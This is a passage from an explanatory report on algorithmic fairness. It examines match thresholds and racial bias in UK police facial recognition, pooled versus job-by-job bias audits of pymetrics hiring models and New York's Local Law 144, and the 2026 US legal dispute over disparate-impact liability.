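A setting of 0.85 looks much better than either 0.8 or 0.9. If the police ran 1,000 searches and half of the suspects were in the database, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 would lose about 8 true matches and prevent 12 or 13 false ones. Moving from 0.85 to 0.9 would lose another 27 or 28 true matches and prevent one more false one. These numbers apply only to pictures as good as the laboratory's, but they suggest that the police could have reduced the bias without giving up a large share of their results.

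The threshold also need not be the same for every group. For Asian men, Asian women and Black women, moving from 0.8 to 0.85 removes nearly all false matches and lowers the true match rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. For Black men, it lowers the true match rate by 3.6 points and prevents hardly any false matches, because few occurred at 0.8. A police force could use 0.85 for the groups that benefit and 0.8 for the rest, but it would then have to sort suspects by race and sex before each search. This raises the same objection as race adjustments in medicine, and many people would trust the police with such a rule less than they would trust a doctor.

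The threshold that forces use is secret, but the Home Office disclosed that, at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. That rate is consistent with a threshold of 0.8 or lower. At 0.7, the lowest threshold in the published results, the false match rate was 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women.

### Three ways to count as equitable

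The National Physical Laboratory asks whether outcomes are "broadly equivalent" between groups. It considers a system equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if any variation is not statistically significant, or if it is inconsequential for the people concerned when police use the system. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a companion test of the planned replacement, states that meeting any one of these conditions is enough.

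A system can have "no variation" between groups in one measure and vary widely in another. At a threshold of 0.9, the false match rate was zero for every group, but the true match rate ranged from 83% to 99%. Software that never returned a match would also have "no variation", because both rates would be zero for every group.

It is right to ask whether a difference is "inconsequential", and the laboratory's glossary defines equitability by this condition alone. But someone has to decide how much extra risk of a police visit is inconsequential, and the laboratory gives no figure.

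Statistical significance is easier to calculate, but it measures something else. A gap is usually called significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the groups are really the same. This depends on both the size of the gap and the number of people tested. At 0.9, the true match rate was 7.1 points lower for Black men than for Black women. With only 51 men and 60 women, the probability was 5.1%, so the gap was not significant. The gap between Black and white people was only 4.4 points, but those groups were larger, and it was significant.

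With twice as many Black volunteers and the same rates, the 7.1-point gap would have been statistically significant, with a probability below 1%. The difference in false matches between men and women at 0.8 was significant, with a probability of 2.5%. With half as many volunteers, that probability would have been about 12%, and the software would have counted as equitable between the sexes under this condition. A supplier that wants a good result therefore has a reason to prefer a small test. The laboratory acknowledges that a smaller group would have made real differences harder to detect.

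Under a stricter rule, the police would state the largest gap they will accept, say three percentage points, and a system would pass only if the test showed that the true gap was smaller. The Cognitec software would fail, since the data on Black men and women are compatible with any gap from roughly zero to 14 points.

### Whose pictures the police search

The number of innocent people affected depends on how often the police search for someone from each group, as well as on the false match rate for those searches. The laboratory estimated this at a threshold of 0.7 by adjusting its results to different mixes of suspects.

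| Share of wrong top candidates | Equal numbers of suspects from each group | Suspects in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 4% | 29% |

Black women's share of the wrong candidates falls from 37% to 9%, and white men's rises from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes from this that the choice of pictures can affect equitability more than bias in the algorithm does. That is right about the totals, but the algorithm's bias remains. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests used in this calculation but 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests but only 29% of the wrong candidates.

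A rough calculation from the published figures shows who would be falsely matched at the 0.8 threshold. If police ran 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database, with suspects in proportion to arrests, about 380 searches for Asian men would produce a false match, compared with about 100 for Black women and fewer than 40 for any other group. Public discussion has concentrated on Black women, who have the highest rate, but on this estimate Asian men would face more false matches than everyone else combined. The estimate is shaky because the laboratory tested only 45 Asian men.

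The real database is about a hundred times larger than the laboratory's, so any picture is much more likely to resemble a stranger's. It is also unlikely to contain equal numbers from each group. If its photographs follow the arrest figures, it holds about six times as many Black women as the test database did, and more than eighty times as many white women. The false match rates for both groups would then be much higher than in the test, but the ratio between them would be closer to eight to one than to a hundred to one.

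Police decisions about whom to search can also be biased. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) gives figures for a related practice, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and checks the face against police databases. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers in South Wales chose to check, compared with 11% of people arrested in the area and about 7% of its population, a disparity that even a perfectly accurate algorithm would not change.

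### The month of the higher threshold

After the warning in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold for a match. In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council wrote that the change significantly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex. It also recorded that the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and that forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

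A possible match is anyone who scores above the threshold, whether or not it is the right person. The documents do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so the police may have lost fewer than three-quarters of their leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced true matches by only 7 points. If police pictures were as clear as the laboratory's, and the council kept to thresholds within the tested range, most of the results that disappeared must have been false. If police pictures are much worse, as blurred CCTV stills often are, the right person will also tend to score low, and the higher threshold may have removed many real leads.

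Figures from Scotland suggest that real leads are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive results from 4,006 searches, or 2%, across the Police National Database and a second database for child abuse investigations. If the rate elsewhere is similar, only about two of the 56 possible matches in every 100 searches would have been useful, and the 14 that remained at the stricter threshold could have included both or neither. The police could have found out by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds.

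### Victims as a reason against a fairness measure

The Home Office defended the technology to the reporters by saying that it would help to put "criminals and rapists behind bars". The laboratory's method does not account for this benefit, because it covers only the people in the submitted pictures and the people in the database. In the replacement test, the laboratory notes that a missed match generally has little effect on the first group and none on the second. That is accurate, but the threshold also affects a woman whose attacker stays free because the software missed him.

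Harm to people outside the comparison is therefore a legitimate, and sometimes strong, reason against a fairness measure. An unsolved rape is far worse than being a wrong candidate, which probably does most people no harm because an operator glances at the photograph and moves on. The simple threshold rule from the Amsterdam case, which weighs the harm of a mistaken investigation against the benefit of a justified one, would support a low threshold here if officers do discard nearly all the wrong candidates.

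This justifies accepting some false matches, but not subjecting Black and Asian people to so many more of them per search. Lazar and Stone hold that poor performance for a disadvantaged group matters when developers could fix it without unreasonable harm to others. Their standard is useful here because it requires an estimate of that harm, and the police had only a count of results. They would have needed to know how many true leads were lost at the higher threshold, for what crimes, and whether a smaller increase would have removed most of the bias while losing fewer leads. They might also have updated the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database runs version 5.5 when 5.9 is available, and Cognitec says the upgrades significantly reduced bias.

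Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also said that false matches waste police time, which harms victims too. The word "convenience" is fair to the police if officers mainly missed having a list of names to look through, but not if the lost leads concerned serious crimes. The council's documents are consistent with either.

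A stricter threshold also harms some victims of crime more than others. At 0.9, the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men, so a victim's chance of having the offender identified would depend partly on the offender's race. Where offenders and victims tend to come from the same community, a threshold that protects innocent Black women from false matches would leave more crimes against Black people unsolved.

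### Whether officers catch the mistakes

The police also argued that people check every result. The *Summary* expresses confidence that training and procedure protect the public from the bias. By November 2025, the chiefs' council had received no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches.

Checks by officers can reduce the harm but may not reduce the inequality. If officers reject 95% of wrong candidates from every group, the ratio of errors between Black and white women stays the same. The laboratory did not examine how well officers reject wrong candidates. Wrongful arrests are only the most visible part of the harm, since nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported.

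In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published its own findings on these searches, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a few cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found operators submitting pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and confirmed that the software is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

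These findings weaken the case for relying on checks instead of a higher threshold, though they do not show that checks usually fail. The case is weaker still because police do not always record their searches, as CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports from the inspection. If a force has no record that a search led officers to someone's door, it cannot report the visit as a mistake. CaraComp also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. This is well above the 56% before the brief change, but outsiders cannot tell why without knowing the threshold or the quality of the pictures.

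The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias*, the police and crime commissioners complained that nobody had told the affected communities either. The people most likely to be harmed by the lower threshold therefore had no opportunity to object when police chiefs restored it.

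### The replacement and the planned law

The more accurate model in the Amsterdam case was hypothetical, but the Home Office has bought a real one, a new algorithm from the company Idemia. On the laboratory's pictures, two pictures of the same person never had a similarity score below 3,981, and pictures of different people never scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores removes the trade-off on these pictures, because it finds every true match and produces no false ones, whatever the person's group.

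The National Physical Laboratory obtained this result with generally good pictures and the same 401 volunteers, only 60 of whom were Black women. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches at the chosen threshold, a sample of 60 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The test included one pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as high as two pictures of the same person. Few people have a twin in the database, but 19 million photographs will contain more close resemblances than 180,000.

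At a threshold far below the recommended range, the new algorithm produced false matches for 9.1% of Black women and 3.2% of white women. The laboratory's test across all six groups did not find this variation significant, though the p-value of 0.068 was close to the cut-off. The gap would matter only if police went below the recommended range. They could again lower the threshold if officers wanted more results, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test allows policing to consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy".

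The Home Office has made stronger claims about the new algorithm over time. In December 2025 a spokesperson said it had "no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, describes it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory's results support the first statement at suitable settings, but no test of 401 people could prove the second. The Home Office had expected the algorithm to be in use in 2026 and now says forces can introduce it from next year. By then, forces will have used the old algorithm for more than two years since learning of its bias.

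In the same announcement, the government promises a law under which an independent watchdog would oversee police use of the technology and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police technologies would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a new code of practice would set standards for every force. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. One proposed safeguard is that police should use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. This suits live cameras in a street but does little to protect someone whose photograph is already in the database.

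William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The details are to come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government has not yet put before Parliament. The government's November announcement did not specify how large a gap between groups would count as bias, or whether forces would have to disclose the threshold they use.

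## Hiring software that passed its audit: counting across all jobs or job by job

The company pymetrics made online games that large employers used to screen job applicants. It took more care over discrimination than most vendors. It tested its models for group differences, paid for an outside audit, and found no racial gap large enough to concern a regulator. In 2026, an independent team examined the company's records one job at a time and found many such gaps. Both calculations were correct, but the earlier one
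 combined applicants across all jobs.

### From games to a recommendation

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics screened applicants. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. A typical position drew about 2,400 applications, so a human was unlikely to look at the ones the model had not recommended.

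This kind of model identifies people who play like the employees the client picked. If most of those employees come from one group, and that group tends to play a little differently from others, the model may favour that group without using anyone's race.

The company tried to prevent this. Each game produced between one and ten measurements, and according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), pymetrics checked every measurement for differences between groups, using a tool it also released to the public. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) explains that the company then tested each finished model before delivery. The outside auditors, working with the company's help, asked whether it had implemented that test correctly and whether anything in the data or the training could defeat it. They found that the seven models they inspected were built to avoid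 group differences, but the later data include more than 500 models.

### The four-fifths rule

Pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule, a convention of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Under the regulation, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, federal agencies will generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a gap that calls for an explanation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. Smaller gaps can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider data from a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere in similar circumstances.

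Bommasani and colleagues required two things before they counted a position as having adverse impact: a ratio below 0.8, and a gap too large to put down to chance. For the second they used this statistic:

z = (difference between the two rates) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A gap is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants. The position fails with 100 applicants in each group (z = 2.83) but passes with 20 in each (z = 1.26), although the ratio of the selection rates is 0.67 in both cases.

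The ratio also depends on the overall share of applicants selected. An employer that interviews 10% of white and 7% of Black applicants fails the rule, with a gap of three percentage points. Software that recommends 90% of white and 73% of Black applicants passes with a gap of 17 points, even though it rejects Black applicants at nearly three times the white rate. The rule is therefore easier to meet in a first screen that lets most people through than in a final hiring decision.

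TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to drop the rule. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact, although that liability is now politically disputed. According to the commission's summary of the plan, quoted in National Law Review, other agencies may continue to apply the guidelines.

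### What the two counts found

The dataset covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied it under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the findings.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
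| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The last two rows use the corrected count, because anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some gaps by chance. The correction used here, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, is designed to keep such flukes to no more than 5% of the positions it flags. It reduces the number of failing positions for Black applicants from 136 to 82. A regulator investigating one employer would be making a single test, so the uncorrected figure may be the relevant one in that case.

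Luck could still explain some of the adverse impact, because each group is compared with whichever group did best in that position, and the best of several groups has often been a little lucky. But luck would affect Hispanic applicants about as much as Black applicants, because the two groups are similar in size and the researchers tested a similar number of positions for each. Black applicants faced adverse impact in 10.6% of positions and Hispanic applicants in 0.8%, so luck cannot explain most of the difference.

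When applications for all jobs are counted together, the software passes only because the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 (52.5/58.3), which is above the 0.8 threshold. The gap of 5.8 percentage points is more than forty times the standard error, given roughly 155,000 applications from Black people and 640,000 from white people. The regulation allows gaps too small to fail the 0.8 test to count as adverse impact when they matter in practice.

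Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, occurring against women in 1.75% of positions and against men in 0.1%. Across all positions combined, the software recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men (53.0% against 52.0%). But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while the equivalent share for Black men was 35.4%. Both shares are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, probably in part because each group is now compared with the most favoured combination of race and sex.

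About 62% of applicants did not identify with any of the four groups in the table, mostly because they did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm because they left out positions where fewer than 30 people stated their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who do not. The data are also international, and London is the most common city, so the study often applies an American standard to people outside the United States.

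Nobody has established why models that passed before delivery produced these gaps. The people who applied for a job may have differed from the people pymetrics tested the model on, just as Amsterdam's model behaved differently with real applicants. The records end in 2022, the year another company bought pymetrics. Its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. Screening by language models has spread since 2022, and findings about game scores may not apply to it.

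### Which count should people accept?

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, suggests imagining software that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them in finance. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job, the result might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the lower group |
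|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

One job fails the rule for white applicants and the other for Black applicants, and both gaps are statistically significant. But the pooled count shows perfect equality.

A Black applicant for the finance job has no reason to accept the pooled count. She did not apply for the warehouse job, so the success of Black applicants there does not compensate her. A white applicant for the warehouse job has the same objection. The pooled count also gives equal weight to recommendations for the two jobs, although the finance job probably pays far more.

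The employer should want the job-by-job count too, because it is responsible for its own hiring and American guidelines assess selection one job at a time. If the two jobs are at different companies, pooling uses each company's figures to excuse the other. With 20 applicants from each group, a small employer can't tell whether a disparity comes from a biased model or from chance. The regulation sensibly allows it to rely on evidence from similar uses elsewhere. That would justify pooling data from several warehouses, but not from a warehouse and a bank.

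The vendor has the strongest argument for pooling. Every model uses its games, so a flaw in them might slightly lower a group's chances in every job. If the impact ratio were 0.85 in each of 500 jobs, no job would fail, and only the combined figures would show how many people had lost out. Pooling also protects the vendor from critics who search hundreds of positions for the worst result.

Pooling results across jobs can hide unequal treatment, but it can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none. Suppose one model recommends 80% of every group and another recommends 40% of every group. If 80 of 100 white applicants apply for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 72% and 48%. The ratio is 0.67, a clear failure, though neither model treats the groups differently. A fair-minded vendor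 would measure the gap within each job, then average those gaps to look for a small, widespread one. The paper's averages appear to be calculated this way, and they give a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates.

Counting job by job also has a drawback. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants in the failing positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 40,833 applications. Pymetrics could have done this without rejecting anyone else, because the number of recommendations isn't limited. But interviews are limited, so employers would have had to hold more of them, or some applicants who got an interview would have lost it to someone newly recommended.

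### Rejected everywhere

A single vendor can also harm people in a way that no comparison of groups will show. Suppose 100 people apply to the same two employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the decisions are independent, about 25 people are rejected by both. If both employers use the same model, 50 are. The number of recommendations and every group's selection rate are the same in both cases. People the model scores highly benefit because they are more often recommended to both employers, while people of any race or sex who play the games badly lose out.

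Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could affect someone's job applications for most of a year. In 42 cases, the same model served more than one employer, and someone who applied to two of those employers would have received the same score for both.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected half its applicants, which is more than the actual average of 41.8%, about 6% of the first group and 0.1% of the second would be rejected everywhere. This comparison is rough because some positions are much stricter than others, but the researchers also calculated the rate expected by chance from each position's own rejection rate. They found that total rejection was significantly more common than expected for every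 number of applications. However, only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants applied to just one.

To find out whether those people would have succeeded if they had applied more widely, Pymetrics ran a random sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. People do not apply to 495 jobs, so the researchers also drew jobs at random from those that each person might plausibly have considered. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

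It is less clear that the shared vendor caused the excess. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance predicts. Of the invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, against an expected 33.3%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten careful employers with ten unrelated tests would often turn down the same weak candidate. The total rejection rate was also much higher in the experiment than with pymetrics, though a callback from an employer is harder to get than a recommendation from software.

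Separating the two explanations would require knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. The study does not measure this, or whether the games predict performance. If the games do predict it, part of the excess comes from ten employers correctly reaching the same view of an applicant. If they do not, a single irrelevant test has repeatedly shut out the same people, whereas ten different irrelevant tests would have spread the rejections across more people.

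The problem is hard for employers to notice. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) gives the example of a firm whose software rejects people with gaps in their employment history. The firm may see nothing wrong with this, and it cannot see that its competitors' software rejects the same people. Those people are not a protected group, so an ordinary bias audit would never count them. A regulator could count them if it obtained a vendor's records across employers, as these researchers did.

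### What New York asks vendors to count

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that relies mainly on such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates in advance that the software will be used. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race, and the two combined, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

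The law permits the pooled count. In a worked example in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, a vendor gives an auditor data from multiple employers, and the auditor merges it into one table. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the software for the first time. An audit that pooled the warehouse and finance jobs would therefore comply with the law and show a ratio of 1.00.

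When software scores candidates but does not select them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. That count is weak evidence of how each group fares with an employer that interviews only the top tenth. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to change anything, whatever the auditor finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, posted by 31 organisations, some of them software vendors. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 62% of the audits, they could not tell which job the software was for. Several employers that used the vendor HireVue appeared to have posted the same results, so readers could not know how much of the data, if any, came from the employer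 that posted them. Some auditors had tested software on scores from a random number generator.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because an audit with a dozen or more categories, some of them tiny, will often produce a low ratio by chance. But 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could actually be below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group being measured. The figure would be 28% if the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

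The small number of audits does not show that most employers are breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or the law doesn't apply to it. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

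The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same material. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

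The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the software where appropriate. These changes should help it catch employers that have no audit or a defective one, but they will not help the finance applicant, whose employer can comply fully with the law and still publish the pooled figure. The city could fix that by also requiring employers to publish the number of positions that fail when counted separately, which a vendor like pymetrics could calculate from records it already holds.

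## The American legal dispute over unequal results

Since 1971, American courts have held that an employer can break the law by using a neutral procedure that excludes more of one group than another, even if nobody intended it to. The rule is meant to catch results like the failing positions in the pymetrics data. The Justice Department now considers the usual reading of the rule unconstitutional, arguing that it pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Europe has kept its own version, but companies there may get to choose how they measure compliance.

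### Two ideas of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The more obvious form is disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact, which requires no such motive, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another and the employer cannot adequately justify the rule.

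The second idea comes from Griggs v. Duke Power. The North Carolina company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Black workers met these requirements less often, partly because the state had long sent them to inferior segregated schools. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers, reasoning that good intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" against a group.

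In 1989 the Court made such claims harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were non-white and most of the other staff were white. The Court held in Wards Cove v. Atonio that this imbalance was not enough, and that workers had to identify the practice that caused it. It also left them with the burden of persuading a judge that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed that last point in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the statute. A case now has three steps:

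1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

The statute does not define business necessity. Many hiring tools will fail if employers must prove that a test predicts performance, but hardly any will if a plausible reason is enough.

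### The June 2026 opinion

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The following February Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the commission applied them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means, replied in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were unconstitutional as applied.

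The office's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which the Supreme Court reads as a ban on intentional discrimination. A law does not violate that guarantee merely because it affects one race more than another. The office then claims that nearly every hiring qualification or procedure has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who is liable for unequal effects is almost always at risk. One way to reduce the risk is to change the procedure until the racial figures look right. But the office argues that an employer who does this is deciding by race, even if the new procedure never mentions race, and is discriminating against whichever group loses. It concludes that because the government could not order employers to do this, the government cannot pressure them into it either.

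The office's main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. It threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued and won. The majority held that the city could not discard the results without strong evidence that it was liable for disparate impact. Justice Scalia added, in an opinion that no other justice joined, that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was constitutional.

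The office saves the provisions by reading them as a tool for detecting intentional discrimination that is hard to prove directly, and it sets three limits. First, a practice meets the test of business necessity if it is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and judges should presume that ordinary selection procedures are job-related. Second, the applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the gap. Third, the applicant must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well, including on cost. By these standards, the commission's rules on validation studies, in which an employer gathers evidence that a test reflects or predicts performance, demand far too much. The office also rejects the commission's encouragement of voluntary affirmative action.

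On 30 June the commission withdrew two documents, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) identifies as *Affirmative Action Appropriate Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* and *Compliance Manual Section 607 on Affirmative Action*. The documents explained when an employer could consider race or sex to remedy past discrimination or open up traditionally segregated jobs. Withdrawing them did not change the law on disparate impact. The commission's vote in December to drop the four-fifths rule came closer to doing so.

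### The replies

Former leaders of the commission, including chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal the next day. According to Husch Blackwell, they argue that Title VII has always covered more than motive, because the 1964 text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They object that the office relied on Scalia's lone opinion and passed over the majority in Ricci, which had reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. They also say the office offers no evidence that the established rule leads employers to make decisions based on race.

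That last objection matters because the constitutional argument depends on a prediction about how employers behave. New Haven shows that an employer can behave as predicted. But an employer with a worrying gap in results can also prove that its test works, or look for one that works as well and excludes fewer people. One city's exam is not enough evidence to tell how often employers do either, or how often they quietly balance the numbers instead.

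Defenders of disparate impact also point out that neutral rules can perpetuate past exclusion. North Carolina kept Black children out of good schools, and Duke Power's education requirement then kept many of them out of good jobs. A model trained on data about a firm's current staff can have a similar effect without any ill will by the vendor. Under the office's reading, the law would apply to such a model only if the circumstances suggested intent.

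Griggs fits this reading poorly. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, yet Duke Power lost over two very similar requirements. The office replies that intentional discrimination was a serious possibility in that case, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts are strong evidence of intent, but the Court proceeded on the basis that there was none and still ruled for the workers.

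The 1991 statute is a further obstacle for the office because Congress deliberately moved the burden of proving business necessity to the employer, and that burden would mean little if any plausible reason could meet it. The office has some support from later cases. In a 2015 housing case, Inclusive Communities, the Court accepted disparate-impact liability but warned that without safeguards it could push defendants towards racial quotas. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026), the Court confined part of the Voting Rights Act to situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the office wants to treat Title VII the same way. The former leaders answer that Callais concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which is very different from an employer's aptitude test.

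The opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue under Title VII or state law. It immediately shifts the work and expense of enforcement from a federal agency to applicants and states. For hiring software, this shift is smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the 2025 order, the commission had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting a private lawsuit.

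### One change to a hiring model

Suppose a vendor tests a model on 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and it recommends 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black ones. The vendor finds that much of the gap comes from a feature that rewards an unbroken employment record, and that this feature barely helps predict performance. Without that feature, the model recommends 54 white and 46 Black applicants.

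If the vendor keeps the old model, a Black applicant whom the model rejects can claim disparate impact. On the traditional reading, the employer would have to show that an unbroken work record matters for the job, which the vendor's own finding would make difficult. On the office's reading, an employer could plausibly want steady employment, so the applicant would probably have to prove that the revised model works just as well, using data that only the vendor holds.

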